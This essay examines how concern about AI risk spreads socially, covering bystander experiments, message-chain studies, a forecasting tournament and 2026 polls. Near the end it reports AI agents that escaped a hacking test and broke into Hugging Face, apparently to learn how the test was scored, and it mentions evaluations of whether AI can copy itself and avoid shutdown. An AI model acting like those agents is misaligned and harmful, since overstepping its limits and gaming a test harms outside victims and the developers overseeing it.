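Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is the best-known use of the smoke experiment in debates about AI. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false, yet people readily leave when one rings. He thinks this is because an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly walking out.

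Yudkowsky argues that no achievement in AI will ever work like this, because people can always explain it away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, it was reasonable to conclude that chess was easier for machines than people had thought. People could say the same about Go two decades later. Even the inventors of a technology can be wrong about how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later.

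Yudkowsky also describes a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that artificial general intelligence was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered, much more tentatively than before. Yudkowsky thinks they had sounded confident earlier because they wanted to say the respectable thing. Two others on the panel had kept quiet while their colleagues agreed with one another, which fits his explanation. But this is one man's memory, and people may also go quiet because a question is hard. Someone can have good reasons to think a technology is decades away without being able to say on the spot what it won't do within two years.

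One reader objected that fire alarms exist because fires are frequent and people can observe them. The reader compared artificial general intelligence to an alien invasion, for which the space industry has no alarm because nobody can be sure aliens exist until the first spaceship appears. Yudkowsky's analogy does assume that there is smoke in the room. Latané and Darley had put the smoke there themselves, and they knew from the students who sat alone how people reacted with nobody to copy. We have no similar baseline for AI, so we can't tell whether a calm person is copying others or has considered the argument and found it weak.

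The online experiments come closest to such a baseline, but their results differ greatly from those of the smoke experiment. Most participants in AI Impacts' largest poll read an argument for AI risk on their own and did not raise their estimate of the danger. If the presence of calm people were all that stopped newcomers from being alarmed, many more of these readers should have reacted. An abstract argument seems less convincing than smoke, even to people who are alone.

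The students who stayed in their seats were also right that there was no fire. They still made a poor choice, since reporting smoke takes almost no effort and ignoring a real fire can be fatal. Some responses to AI risk, such as reading more about it, are just as easy. Others, such as halting a large industry, would do a lot of harm if the danger turned out not to exist, and it is reasonable to want better evidence before supporting them.

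### Speaking up a little at a time

Grace agrees that shame about looking afraid makes people less cautious, but she doubts that they need a fire alarm to overcome it, partly because alarms often fail. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment with an alarm also ringing, a woman on her own jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed where they were. One of Yudkowsky's readers wrote that they feel even more awkward reacting to a fire alarm than to smoke, so they normally ignore alarms.

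In Grace's experience, concern usually grows in steps. For example, someone tentatively asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Scientists reacted in roughly this way to the risks of recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. A few worried first, and although others opposed them until the end, the concern led to a conference on the dangers.

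She also thinks a change in who is worried can do more than a technical breakthrough. A person who says "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is a problem" doesn't have to defend their own judgement. The 2023 statement on extinction gave people many more names to point to. In 2017 Yudkowsky had written that people would never be able to look around and see that it was safe to call AGI imminent and act. The statement doesn't refute this, because it gives no date for AGI and many experts still disagree with it. But it probably made worry much less embarrassing, even though no event had settled the argument.

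Grace invites readers to test her idea on several things they are calm about, including soil loss, spiders and the conspiracy theory that Democratic elites drink children's blood. Social shame may well be part of why some people don't take that theory seriously, and they are still right not to. Someone who knows that embarrassment suppresses fear has a reason to look at the evidence again, but can't tell from that alone which fears are justified.

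### One person with a different threshold

If some people speak up early and others wait for others to go first, the outcome can depend on very small differences between groups. In an example the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked through in 1978, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. A group of 100 colleagues deciding whether to sign an open letter about AI risk might include one person with a threshold of 0, who will sign alone, one with a threshold of 1, one with a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99.

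The first person signs. The colleague with a threshold of 1 sees one signature and adds another, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 have signed.

Suppose instead that the person with a threshold of 1 is slightly more cautious and has a threshold of 2. The first person signs as before, but everyone else now needs to see at least two signatures, so the letter stays at one name. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and a survey would find the two offices almost identical. A visitor who saw the letters might still conclude that one office is full of alarmed people and the other has one eccentric.

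A single outsider could also change the result. If someone from another department signed the second letter, the two people waiting for a second name would sign too, and then so would everyone else. This is one reason campaigners care so much about getting the first few prominent signatures.

Granovetter chose these numbers to make the effect as dramatic as possible, and most groups are probably less fragile. If five of the 100 colleagues were willing to sign alone, raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 would make no difference. The example also assumes that everyone can see every signature. In a real office, people mostly know what a few friends think, so the outcome also depends on who knows whom. Researchers can't easily measure thresholds beforehand, because people may not know how many colleagues it would take to persuade them to sign.

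The smoke experiment suggests that a person's threshold may depend on who is watching as well as on how many have already acted. Three quarters of the students who were alone acted without anyone else acting first, which would give them a threshold of 0. Yet in most of the groups of three, nobody acted, so being the first of three to act is evidently different from acting alone.

The model also describes only what people are willing to do in public, which is one of the four parts of alarm. Each of the 100 colleagues might have privately given the same probability of catastrophe before the first signature and after the last.

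### What happens to a message along the way

Most people hear the argument about AI from someone who heard it from someone else, and each person may leave things out or change the emphasis. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier studied this by arranging people in chains of ten. Each person told the next about triclosan, a chemical that kills bacteria.

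The messages became shorter and less accurate as they moved along the chain, but people passed on their sense of triclosan's risk more faithfully than the facts. Moussaid and colleagues attribute this to people adjusting a message to fit what they already believe, which then influences the next person's judgement. In their computer simulations of this process, small biases tended to become more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

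Something similar could easily happen to Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument about AI. After a few retellings, a frightened person might pass it on as "AI is going to kill us all" and an amused one as "some people think the robots are coming." Someone who hears either version learns how the speaker feels but very little about the argument.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether this process makes messages more negative, especially about dangers that people dread. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, for 14 chains. The first person in each chain read about 1,500 words of balanced articles on either nuclear energy or food additives, then wrote a message for the next person. That person read only the message and wrote a new one, and so on. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position. On one branch, the sixth person also read the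 original articles, and on the other, they read only the latest message.

Messages grew more negative as people passed them on. Across the chains, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. Participants also rated the risk of their topic about 13 points higher out of 100 after reading and writing messages than before. The rise was about the same for both topics, although people dreaded nuclear energy more.

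Jagiello and Hills showed that people wrote more negatively about nuclear energy than about food additives, but left open whether negativity about nuclear energy also grows faster as a message is passed on. They conclude that dread makes social amplification worse. The increase in negativity along the chain was statistically clear for nuclear energy and not for food additives, but when they compared the two increases, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The argument that AI could cause extinction has many of the qualities that people dread, so it might start out more frightening than a message about food additives without becoming more frightening at each retelling.

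They also found that people who received a more negative message wrote a more negative one. In their regression, a message with 20 percentage points more negative content was followed by one about 11 points more negative. If that relationship held at every step, the difference would shrink to about six points after two steps and two points after four, so one alarmist at the start would have little effect on someone far down the chain. The messages still became more negative along the chain, so on average people must have added negativity of their own.

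People who reported knowing more about the topic tended to write less negative messages and to change their minds less. The link between knowledge and messages was clear for food additives but not for nuclear energy. Most newcomers know little about AI risk, so second-hand accounts may influence them especially easily.

When the sixth person in a chain saw the original articles, they distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% when they did not. The messages were about as negative either way, so Jagiello and Hills called the balanced information ineffectual at reducing bias. That conclusion is too strong, because they made the comparison with only seven chains on each topic and could have missed a moderate calming effect.

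*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a 2020 follow-up by a team that included two of the triclosan researchers, suggests that stress dampens the spread of alarm rather than increasing it. The 146 participants read six articles about triclosan, from sources as different as Greenpeace and a cosmetics trade association, and then had 17 minutes to write to another participant. Those under stress became less concerned about the chemical than the others did. Someone who hears about AI risk during a stressful week may be slower to take it in, though one experiment on a chemical in soap is weak evidence for that.

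### Why calm spreads in one experiment and alarm in the other

People in the smoke-filled room made one another calmer, while people in the message chains made one another more worried. One likely reason is that participants in the chains had to write about a risk, so nobody was going to think them cowardly for mentioning a danger in the articles. In the smoke-filled room, it was hard to raise the subject at all. The same person might say nothing about AI at a dinner with relaxed friends, then go home and send an alarming article to a cousin.

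The experimenters also made sure that every message reached somebody, so the chains never broke. Outside the laboratory, people usually don't repeat a warning they find dull or silly. Those who do repeat it are probably more worried than average, so a warning could become more frightening as it spreads while most people never hear it.

In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework that covers the spread of both calm and alarm. They argued that the response to a hazard depends on what happens to information about it as well as on the physical harm. A warning passes through what they called amplification stations, such as scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends, and each can strengthen or weaken it. *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* lists eight steps in this process. A person first notices the warning, then interprets it, draws conclusions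 and compares it with other messages.

The same person can act as more than one kind of station. According to *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors*, individuals interpret a risk through their own values, while people acting for a group or institution follow its rules. A journalist might dismiss the risk of extinction among friends but still put it in a headline because the newspaper wants readers. A pastor who is privately terrified might decide that a sermon should comfort people.

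*Media amplification under the floodlight* divides the process into two stages. First, a striking event attracts attention, and people and news organisations pass on messages about it. Then, if the signal grows strong enough, it has wider effects, which can include higher insurance costs or a loss of trust in institutions. The first stage can be fast. Jagiello and Hills report that after doctors diagnosed the first case of Ebola in the United States, Twitter posts about the disease rose from 100 a minute to 6,000, and some wrongly claimed that it spread through air, water and food.

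The framework helps organise these observations, but it predicts little because it fits whether people become more afraid (amplification) or less afraid (attenuation). *The social amplification of risk framework*, a 2022 review, describes it as a conceptual framework, not a theory.

The word "amplification" also suggests that there is a correct level of concern to compare people's reactions with. For motorcycles or X-rays, researchers can at least start from estimates of yearly deaths. Specialists disagree too widely about AI to provide such a starting point, so whether the public seems to have amplified a tiny risk or ignored an enormous one depends on whose estimates you trust.

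### Did the circle change its members?

Suppose nine of the ten people in a university reading group on AI risk think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. They may have persuaded one another, as the message chains suggest people can. Or people who were already worried may have been more likely to join. Social scientists call the first process influence and the second selection. The same question arises with calm groups, and with machine-learning researchers who share their colleagues' views.

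Selection can continue after a group forms. Imagine another group that starts with four alarmed members and six calm ones, and five of the calm members leave because they find the meetings tedious. Four of the remaining five are alarmed, so the alarmed share has doubled from 40% to 80% without anyone changing their mind. A researcher who met only the remaining members might think the group had persuaded people to become alarmed.

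Participants' choice of company can't explain the results of these experiments, because Latané and Darley decided who sat with the passive actors, and people in the message chains didn't choose whose message they read. The results are therefore good evidence that people can influence one another's reactions to danger. They don't show how much of the agreement in a real social circle comes from influence, because people choose most of their friends and many of their colleagues.

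*Echo Chambers and Homophily in the Diffusion of Risk Information*, a 2025 paper about genetically modified organisms, argues that research on isolated individuals misses how views of risk spread through networks. But similar people tend to form ties, which is called homophily, so even a complete map of a network at one moment wouldn't show whether friends who agree became friends first or agreed first.

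Researchers need to know whether people became alarmed before or after joining a group. They could ask people about AI risk before they join a company, church or reading group, and several times afterwards. If most of the alarmed members were already alarmed when they arrived, the group can't have caused much of the alarm. If they arrived with ordinary views and changed over the following year, the group may have caused a lot of it. The researchers would also have to follow people who left, or they would make the mistake in the example above.

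Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because the members might all have changed their minds after seeing the same news. Comparing them with similar people who saw the news but didn't join would help, and random assignment would be better still. A university that assigns first-year roommates at random could ask students about AI before they arrive and again at the end of the year. If students with a worried roommate became more worried than students with a calm one, the reason couldn't be that worried people had chosen each other's company.

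Pluralistic ignorance needs a different test, which asks people both what they think and what they believe others think. In Severin Field's survey, more than three quarters of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same experts had guessed that only 40% of their colleagues would agree, that would be strong evidence that many were mistaking silence for calm. Jeff Clune's remark about careers makes such a gap plausible, at least in the past, but doesn't measure it. People who spend their time among worried friends may instead overestimate how many others are worried, and a sceptic in that circle may keep quiet.

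## Sceptics who were argued with at length

People who dismiss the risk from AI after one headline, or because everyone around them seems calm, may never have considered the argument properly. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, paid eleven sceptics to spend eight weeks reading about the risk, debating it with eleven worried people and revising their forecasts. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

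### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had seen something similar in a 2022 tournament, when it asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with very good records at predicting events) about threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

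Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had heard little of the case for AI risk, or hadn't heard it from anyone who could argue it well. The institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

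Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project.

The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk. They then debated the worried participants on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with experts, including one from Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By comparison, Vael Gates spent about an hour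 with each machine-learning researcher.

The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

These eleven sceptics were probably harder to persuade than most people. They had stayed below 1% in a tournament full of debate, so the institute's selection would have left out anyone the debate had persuaded. Small changes are also common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that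 the researchers classed as "complicated".

The institute's definition of catastrophe was also narrow. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which billions of people survive but AI systems hold all the power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to this in a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, because he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. A broader question might have produced higher numbers on both sides. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%.

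### What the two sides disagreed about

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The arguments sceptics listed for the worried side closely resembled those the worried participants listed, and the reverse was also true. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

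The groups also agreed that AI would probably come to outperform humans at most mental work, which many of Gates's interviewees had doubted, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

Sceptics expected people to stay in charge for a long time because AI would struggle with the last few per cent of tasks, much as rare situations on the road have held up self-driving cars. They thought that robots would lag behind software and that companies or governments might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They also thought killing every human would be very hard, and saw no strong reason why an AI would want to. One suggested that an AI might be just as happy doing pure mathematics.

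The worried participants replied that an AI with almost any large goal would have uses for the resources that people live on, and that it could act through computers or hired humans, without robots. Their median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

The difference in dates helps explain another result. The institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below four out of ten. These were the median estimates.

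| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The sceptics evidently thought serious trouble from AI was more likely than their 0.12% suggests, though they expected much of it long after everyone now alive had died. Many of them considered even their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. One of them, though usually labelled a sceptic, gave the problem a high priority, writing that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance because both were "too damn high".

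Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreements that went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Worried participants started instead from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. An hour of discussion about language models is unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

### Whose change of mind would matter

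Participants spent much of the project looking for what they called cruxes, events by 2030 from which they would learn the most about the risk by 2100. They and the institute came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

Each group found a change of mind by people like themselves the most informative of these events. The median worried participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates. "They seem to think very differently to me", one said. But the median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

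This could be because participants wanted to agree with their peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted their peers' reasoning and would infer that those peers had learned something important. The answers fit both explanations, as did the results of the nanotechnology experiments, in which people followed experts who shared their values. Either way, when a worried person quotes an alignment researcher to a sceptic, the sceptic may give that evidence no weight.

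### Why a shared fact can widen the gap

Two people can accept the same fact, agree on how strong the evidence is, and end up further apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and her friend puts it at 20%. They learn that an AI system has copied itself to other computers, and both consider this five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Each should therefore multiply their odds by five. The sceptic's odds go from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5%. Her friend's odds go from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56%.

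The gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 51, though neither has made a mistake. Measured in odds, they disagree as much as before, because the friend's odds are still about 25 times the sceptic's.

If they also disagree about how strong the evidence is, the gap grows on either measure. The table compares this case with the first one, and with a reassuring fact that both consider five times as likely if there is no danger.

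| What they learn | Sceptic (1% before) | Friend (20% before) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think it five times likelier if the danger is real | 4.8% | 55.6% | 51 |
| She thinks it twice as likely, her friend ten times | 2.0% | 71.4% | 69 |
| Both think it five times likelier if there is no danger | 0.2% | 4.8% | 5 |

With enough strong evidence, the two would come to agree. After six independent facts like the first, both would be above 99%. But one participant in the institute's project put the risk at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, and the same six facts would leave that person below 0.002%.

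The strongest crux that the institute found works like the last row of the table. The question was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a worried participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, which would widen the gap. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Both thought METR probably wouldn't find them, so they could expect the gap to shrink on average, but only by about one percentage point.

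Their answers imply that neither thought the test very informative. A positive result is about 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, according to Yael's figures, and only 1.1 times as likely according to Blake's.

People can even disagree about whether the same fact makes a catastrophe more or less likely. The institute asked what participants would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said they would think a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said they wouldn't change their estimate. Both groups were divided. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

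Rational people can go on disagreeing like this if they start from different probabilities. Robert Aumann proved that two rational people must have identical estimates if they start from the same probabilities and their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge between them. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting points is problematic, and it clearly fails for people who disagree about how quickly the world can change.

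The institute has since compared some of the 2022 forecasts with events. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a second-hand account from You On AI Field Guide, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found specialists and superforecasters had both badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on tests. If that is right, sceptics who relied on slow progress have a reason to reconsider. The finding is weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would want to harm people or could kill everyone, and the worried side's specialists were wrong about the pace too.

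### Advice for persuading acquaintances

Most worried people have much less than 80 hours of a sceptic's time. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, advises them not to sound embarrassed. He thinks listeners pick up on a speaker's shame and treat the concern as shameful. They are more likely to take it seriously, he says, if the speaker treats it as obvious and sensible. He doesn't want anyone to pretend to be more certain than they are.

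Soares also thinks that saying even a very small chance of extinction deserves attention does harm, partly because hardly anyone who has studied the subject considers the chance very small. The institute's sceptics are an exception. They had studied it for weeks and still put the risk at about 0.1%.

Soares's evidence is his own experience, including conversations with elected officials, and the endorsements his book received, which he found surprisingly strong. But people who endorse a book are not a fair sample of those who hear its argument. One reader objected that his example of a successful conversation showed which beliefs are well received, not how to express them. The smoke-filled room experiment gives his advice some indirect support, because the people there were influenced by how others behaved. Another reader noticed that the sentences he recommends mostly begin with what the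 speaker thinks, which leaves the listener free to disagree.

The forum guide *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat* puts more weight on listening. It advises readers to work out what the other person doesn't yet know, answer the question that person asked, be honest about what they themselves don't know, and stop if they start repeating a point. The only evidence it gives for this advice is the writer's belief that they are "pretty good" at convincing people.

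Listening for the real objection is sensible, and would have helped the student whose mother said "Whoa!" find out what had alarmed her. But the guide tells readers to assume that an intelligent person who doesn't expect AI to kill everyone is missing some facts or hasn't yet drawn the right conclusion from them. While that may be true of many newcomers, it poorly describes sceptics who could state the worried side's case well and still rejected it.

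*Handling Common Reactions*, by the campaign group ControlAI, offers prepared replies to common objections. If someone says the danger sounds like science fiction, it suggests pointing to what AI can already do and to technologies that experts once called impossible, such as the aeroplane. If someone says there are more immediate problems, it suggests replying that company leaders expect human-level AI within a few years, and that losing control of AI would make every other problem irrelevant. If someone calls the concern anti-progress, it suggests saying that one supports AI development and that safety makes innovation possible.

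ControlAI cites no test of these replies. The second at least answers the most common objection to the 2023 statement on extinction. The comparison with aeroplanes is weak because it leaves out the inventions that people predicted but never got. ControlAI also recommends quoting the heads of AI companies to sceptics, although the argument from expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' online polls.

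It advises responding to scepticism by acknowledging the other person's point and then building a "bridge" back to the core message. This suits a television interview, where the speaker has two minutes and a large audience. But a friend may notice that the reply was prepared in advance.

### Methods tested on other subjects

Researchers have had more success changing beliefs that many people assume argument can't change. In the experiments in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot, which replied with evidence against their particular version of it. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted. The chatbot also worked when people thought it was human, so its success can't depend entirely on people seeing a machine as neutral.

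People may still find it easier to concede to a machine than to a person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who believed they were debating a person. This is only a correlation, and some participants may have decided that their opponent was an AI because they had changed their minds.

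Campaigners have also tried deep canvassing, a long conversation in which they ask about a person's experiences and listen without judging. They have often used it on subjects such as prejudice, where the person can remember being treated unfairly. No one has experienced an AI takeover, so a canvasser would have to start with something else, perhaps a time when the person trusted a technology or a company and regretted it.

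Neither method has an obvious equivalent for AI risk. The chatbot could correct conspiracy theories because there was good evidence against them, whereas experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of thousands. A chatbot designed to frighten people about AI or to reassure them might work, but that wouldn't show that their beliefs had become more accurate. Gates's interviews resembled long, friendly conversations in some ways, but they were not a controlled test.

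### When it is reasonable to resist an argument

Someone who can't find the flaw in a persuasive case that AI will kill everyone isn't necessarily being stubborn if they still don't believe it. Most people have heard a persuasive argument for something false. They regularly encounter conspiracy theories, get-rich-quick schemes and miracle cures, and they don't have the time or knowledge to refute each one.

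Suppose one in every 100 warnings of global catastrophe is correct. A listener finds 90% of the correct warnings convincing. She also finds 30% of the false ones convincing, because their supporters have had years to improve the arguments. Out of 1,000 warnings, nine of the ten correct ones and 297 of the 990 false ones will convince her. When a warning convinces her, she should therefore give it only about a 3% chance of being right.

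A listener who is better at spotting bad arguments should react more strongly to one that convinces her. If false warnings convinced her only 3% of the time, she should give a warning she finds convincing about a 23% chance of being true. How far an argument should move people therefore depends partly on how well they can judge such arguments, and a newcomer to AI has good reason to be modest about that ability.

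Arguments with many steps also tend to feel stronger than they are. If each of Joe Carlsmith's six premises has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 12% chance. The institute's sceptics made this point repeatedly. Some of the worried participants answered that survival also requires many things to go right, and that past false alarms are a poor guide to a technology unlike any before it.

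Caution about arguments doesn't justify extreme confidence that they are wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the worried group's reasoning is sound, and that reasoning implies a 20% risk, then the risk is at least 0.2%, slightly more than the median sceptic's final estimate. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion has to be almost certain that the whole line of reasoning fails, which requires more confidence in their own judgement than accepting the worried group's argument does.

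It also matters whether a sceptic can name something that would change their mind, and most of those in the institute's project could. They gave little weight to theory, but a positive result in the METR tests would have raised their median estimate tenfold, to 1%. The worried side can agree that waiting for evidence is usually wise but object that the first convincing demonstration of this danger may come too late to act on. The sceptics expected society to notice dangerous AI early and respond well, so they saw less risk in waiting.

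## The incidents of summer 2026 and public alarm

Few people will spend 80 hours on the argument about AI risk, as the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did. Many Americans instead encountered it through the news in 2026. In July, AI agents broke into a company's computer systems, and in September a researcher resigned because he feared for humanity's survival.

### A break-in and a resignation

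OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes that neither company noticed at first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

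A newcomer could learn from the breach that AI agents can attack outsiders without being asked to, and that their developer may not notice immediately. Like the agent that ignored the moved coin, these agents pursued something their developers didn't intend, but this time there was a victim. The breach is much weaker evidence that humanity could lose control for good, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it found out.

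In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, echoed the warning and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%.

Coxon's resignation showed newcomers that someone inside a leading company took the danger seriously enough to leave, though it added no technical evidence. According to NDTV, he left before his equity in Anthropic vested, so his warning is hard to dismiss as advertising. He could still be sincere but wrong, and researchers who see no reason to resign rarely make the news.

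### How a small accident can cause great alarm

In *Perception of risk*, Paul Slovic argues that people judge an accident partly by what it implies about the future. A train crash may kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power, because people took it as a sign that something much worse could happen. Slovic calls such an accident a signal, and he expects the strongest signals to come from hazards that score high on dread and unknown risk.

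The Hugging Face breach could work the same way. It killed nobody, but it involved a new technology that even its developers don't fully understand. Coxon's resignation was not an accident and did no direct harm, so it could alarm people only through what it implied.

Some observers had expected an event to matter more than any argument. In a discussion hosted by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make voters care more about AI and worried that it would take a crisis. Lakshya Jain compared the situation to abortion. He said that before Roe v. Wade was overturned, polls showed that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022.

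An accident serves as a warning only to people who hear about it and see it as a sign of something larger. Someone who blames one company's careless testing may conclude that the company needs better tests and think no more about it.

### Whether alarm rose

The best way to measure the effect would be to ask similar samples the same question just before July and again after the September warnings. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) provides a good baseline. Between 22 and 28 June, before both incidents, 52% of adults said that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The survey sampled 3,488 people (SSRS, 2026). The share had risen from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and had barely changed by June 2026.

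Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, and 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In a second survey with the same title, released on 30 September, 53% gave that answer to the same question. The large rise had come before the summer, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

The Straits Times reports a small increase on a different question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the pollsters began asking in March. However, if the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The August poll also came after the breach, so the comparison is more useful for judging the effect of the September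 warnings than that of the breach.

Polls on the pace of AI show no clear jump either. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said AI was moving too fast in a May poll by The Economist and YouGov. YouGov found 63% between 25 and 27 July, shortly after the breach became public. In October, Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The pollsters may have worded their questions differently, so the lower figures don't show that worry fell.

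YouGov found a sharper change in its poll of 18 to 21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

None of these questions is about extinction. The Quinnipiac question could easily miss an effect on that fear, because a person horrified by the breach might still expect AI to be useful in their daily life.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Some of the liberals' increase may date from the summer, but it could have happened at any time in the previous three years. In March 2026 YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that question didn't name AI.

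No pollster seems to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before July and again in September, so the effect of the two incidents on that fear is unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower AI development in September, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Even if matching polls had shown a rise in fear that month, it could have been a response to Amodei, Coxon, the breach or all three.

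### How many people fear extinction

Polls after the incidents differ widely on how many people fear extinction. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) summarises a survey of 2,064 US adults for Politico, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one for ABC News and the Washington Post.

| Poll | Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
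| Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC News/Washington Post, October | A high risk of human extinction because of AI | 33% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Quinnipiac's figure may be so high because people can call themselves "concerned" about extinction if they think it would be terrible but very unlikely. The ABC poll's 33% is hard to compare with Jain's June poll, in which 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely. The difference might reflect growing fear, but Jain's poll asked about likelihood, while ABC's asked about "high risk" and included adults who aren't registered to vote.

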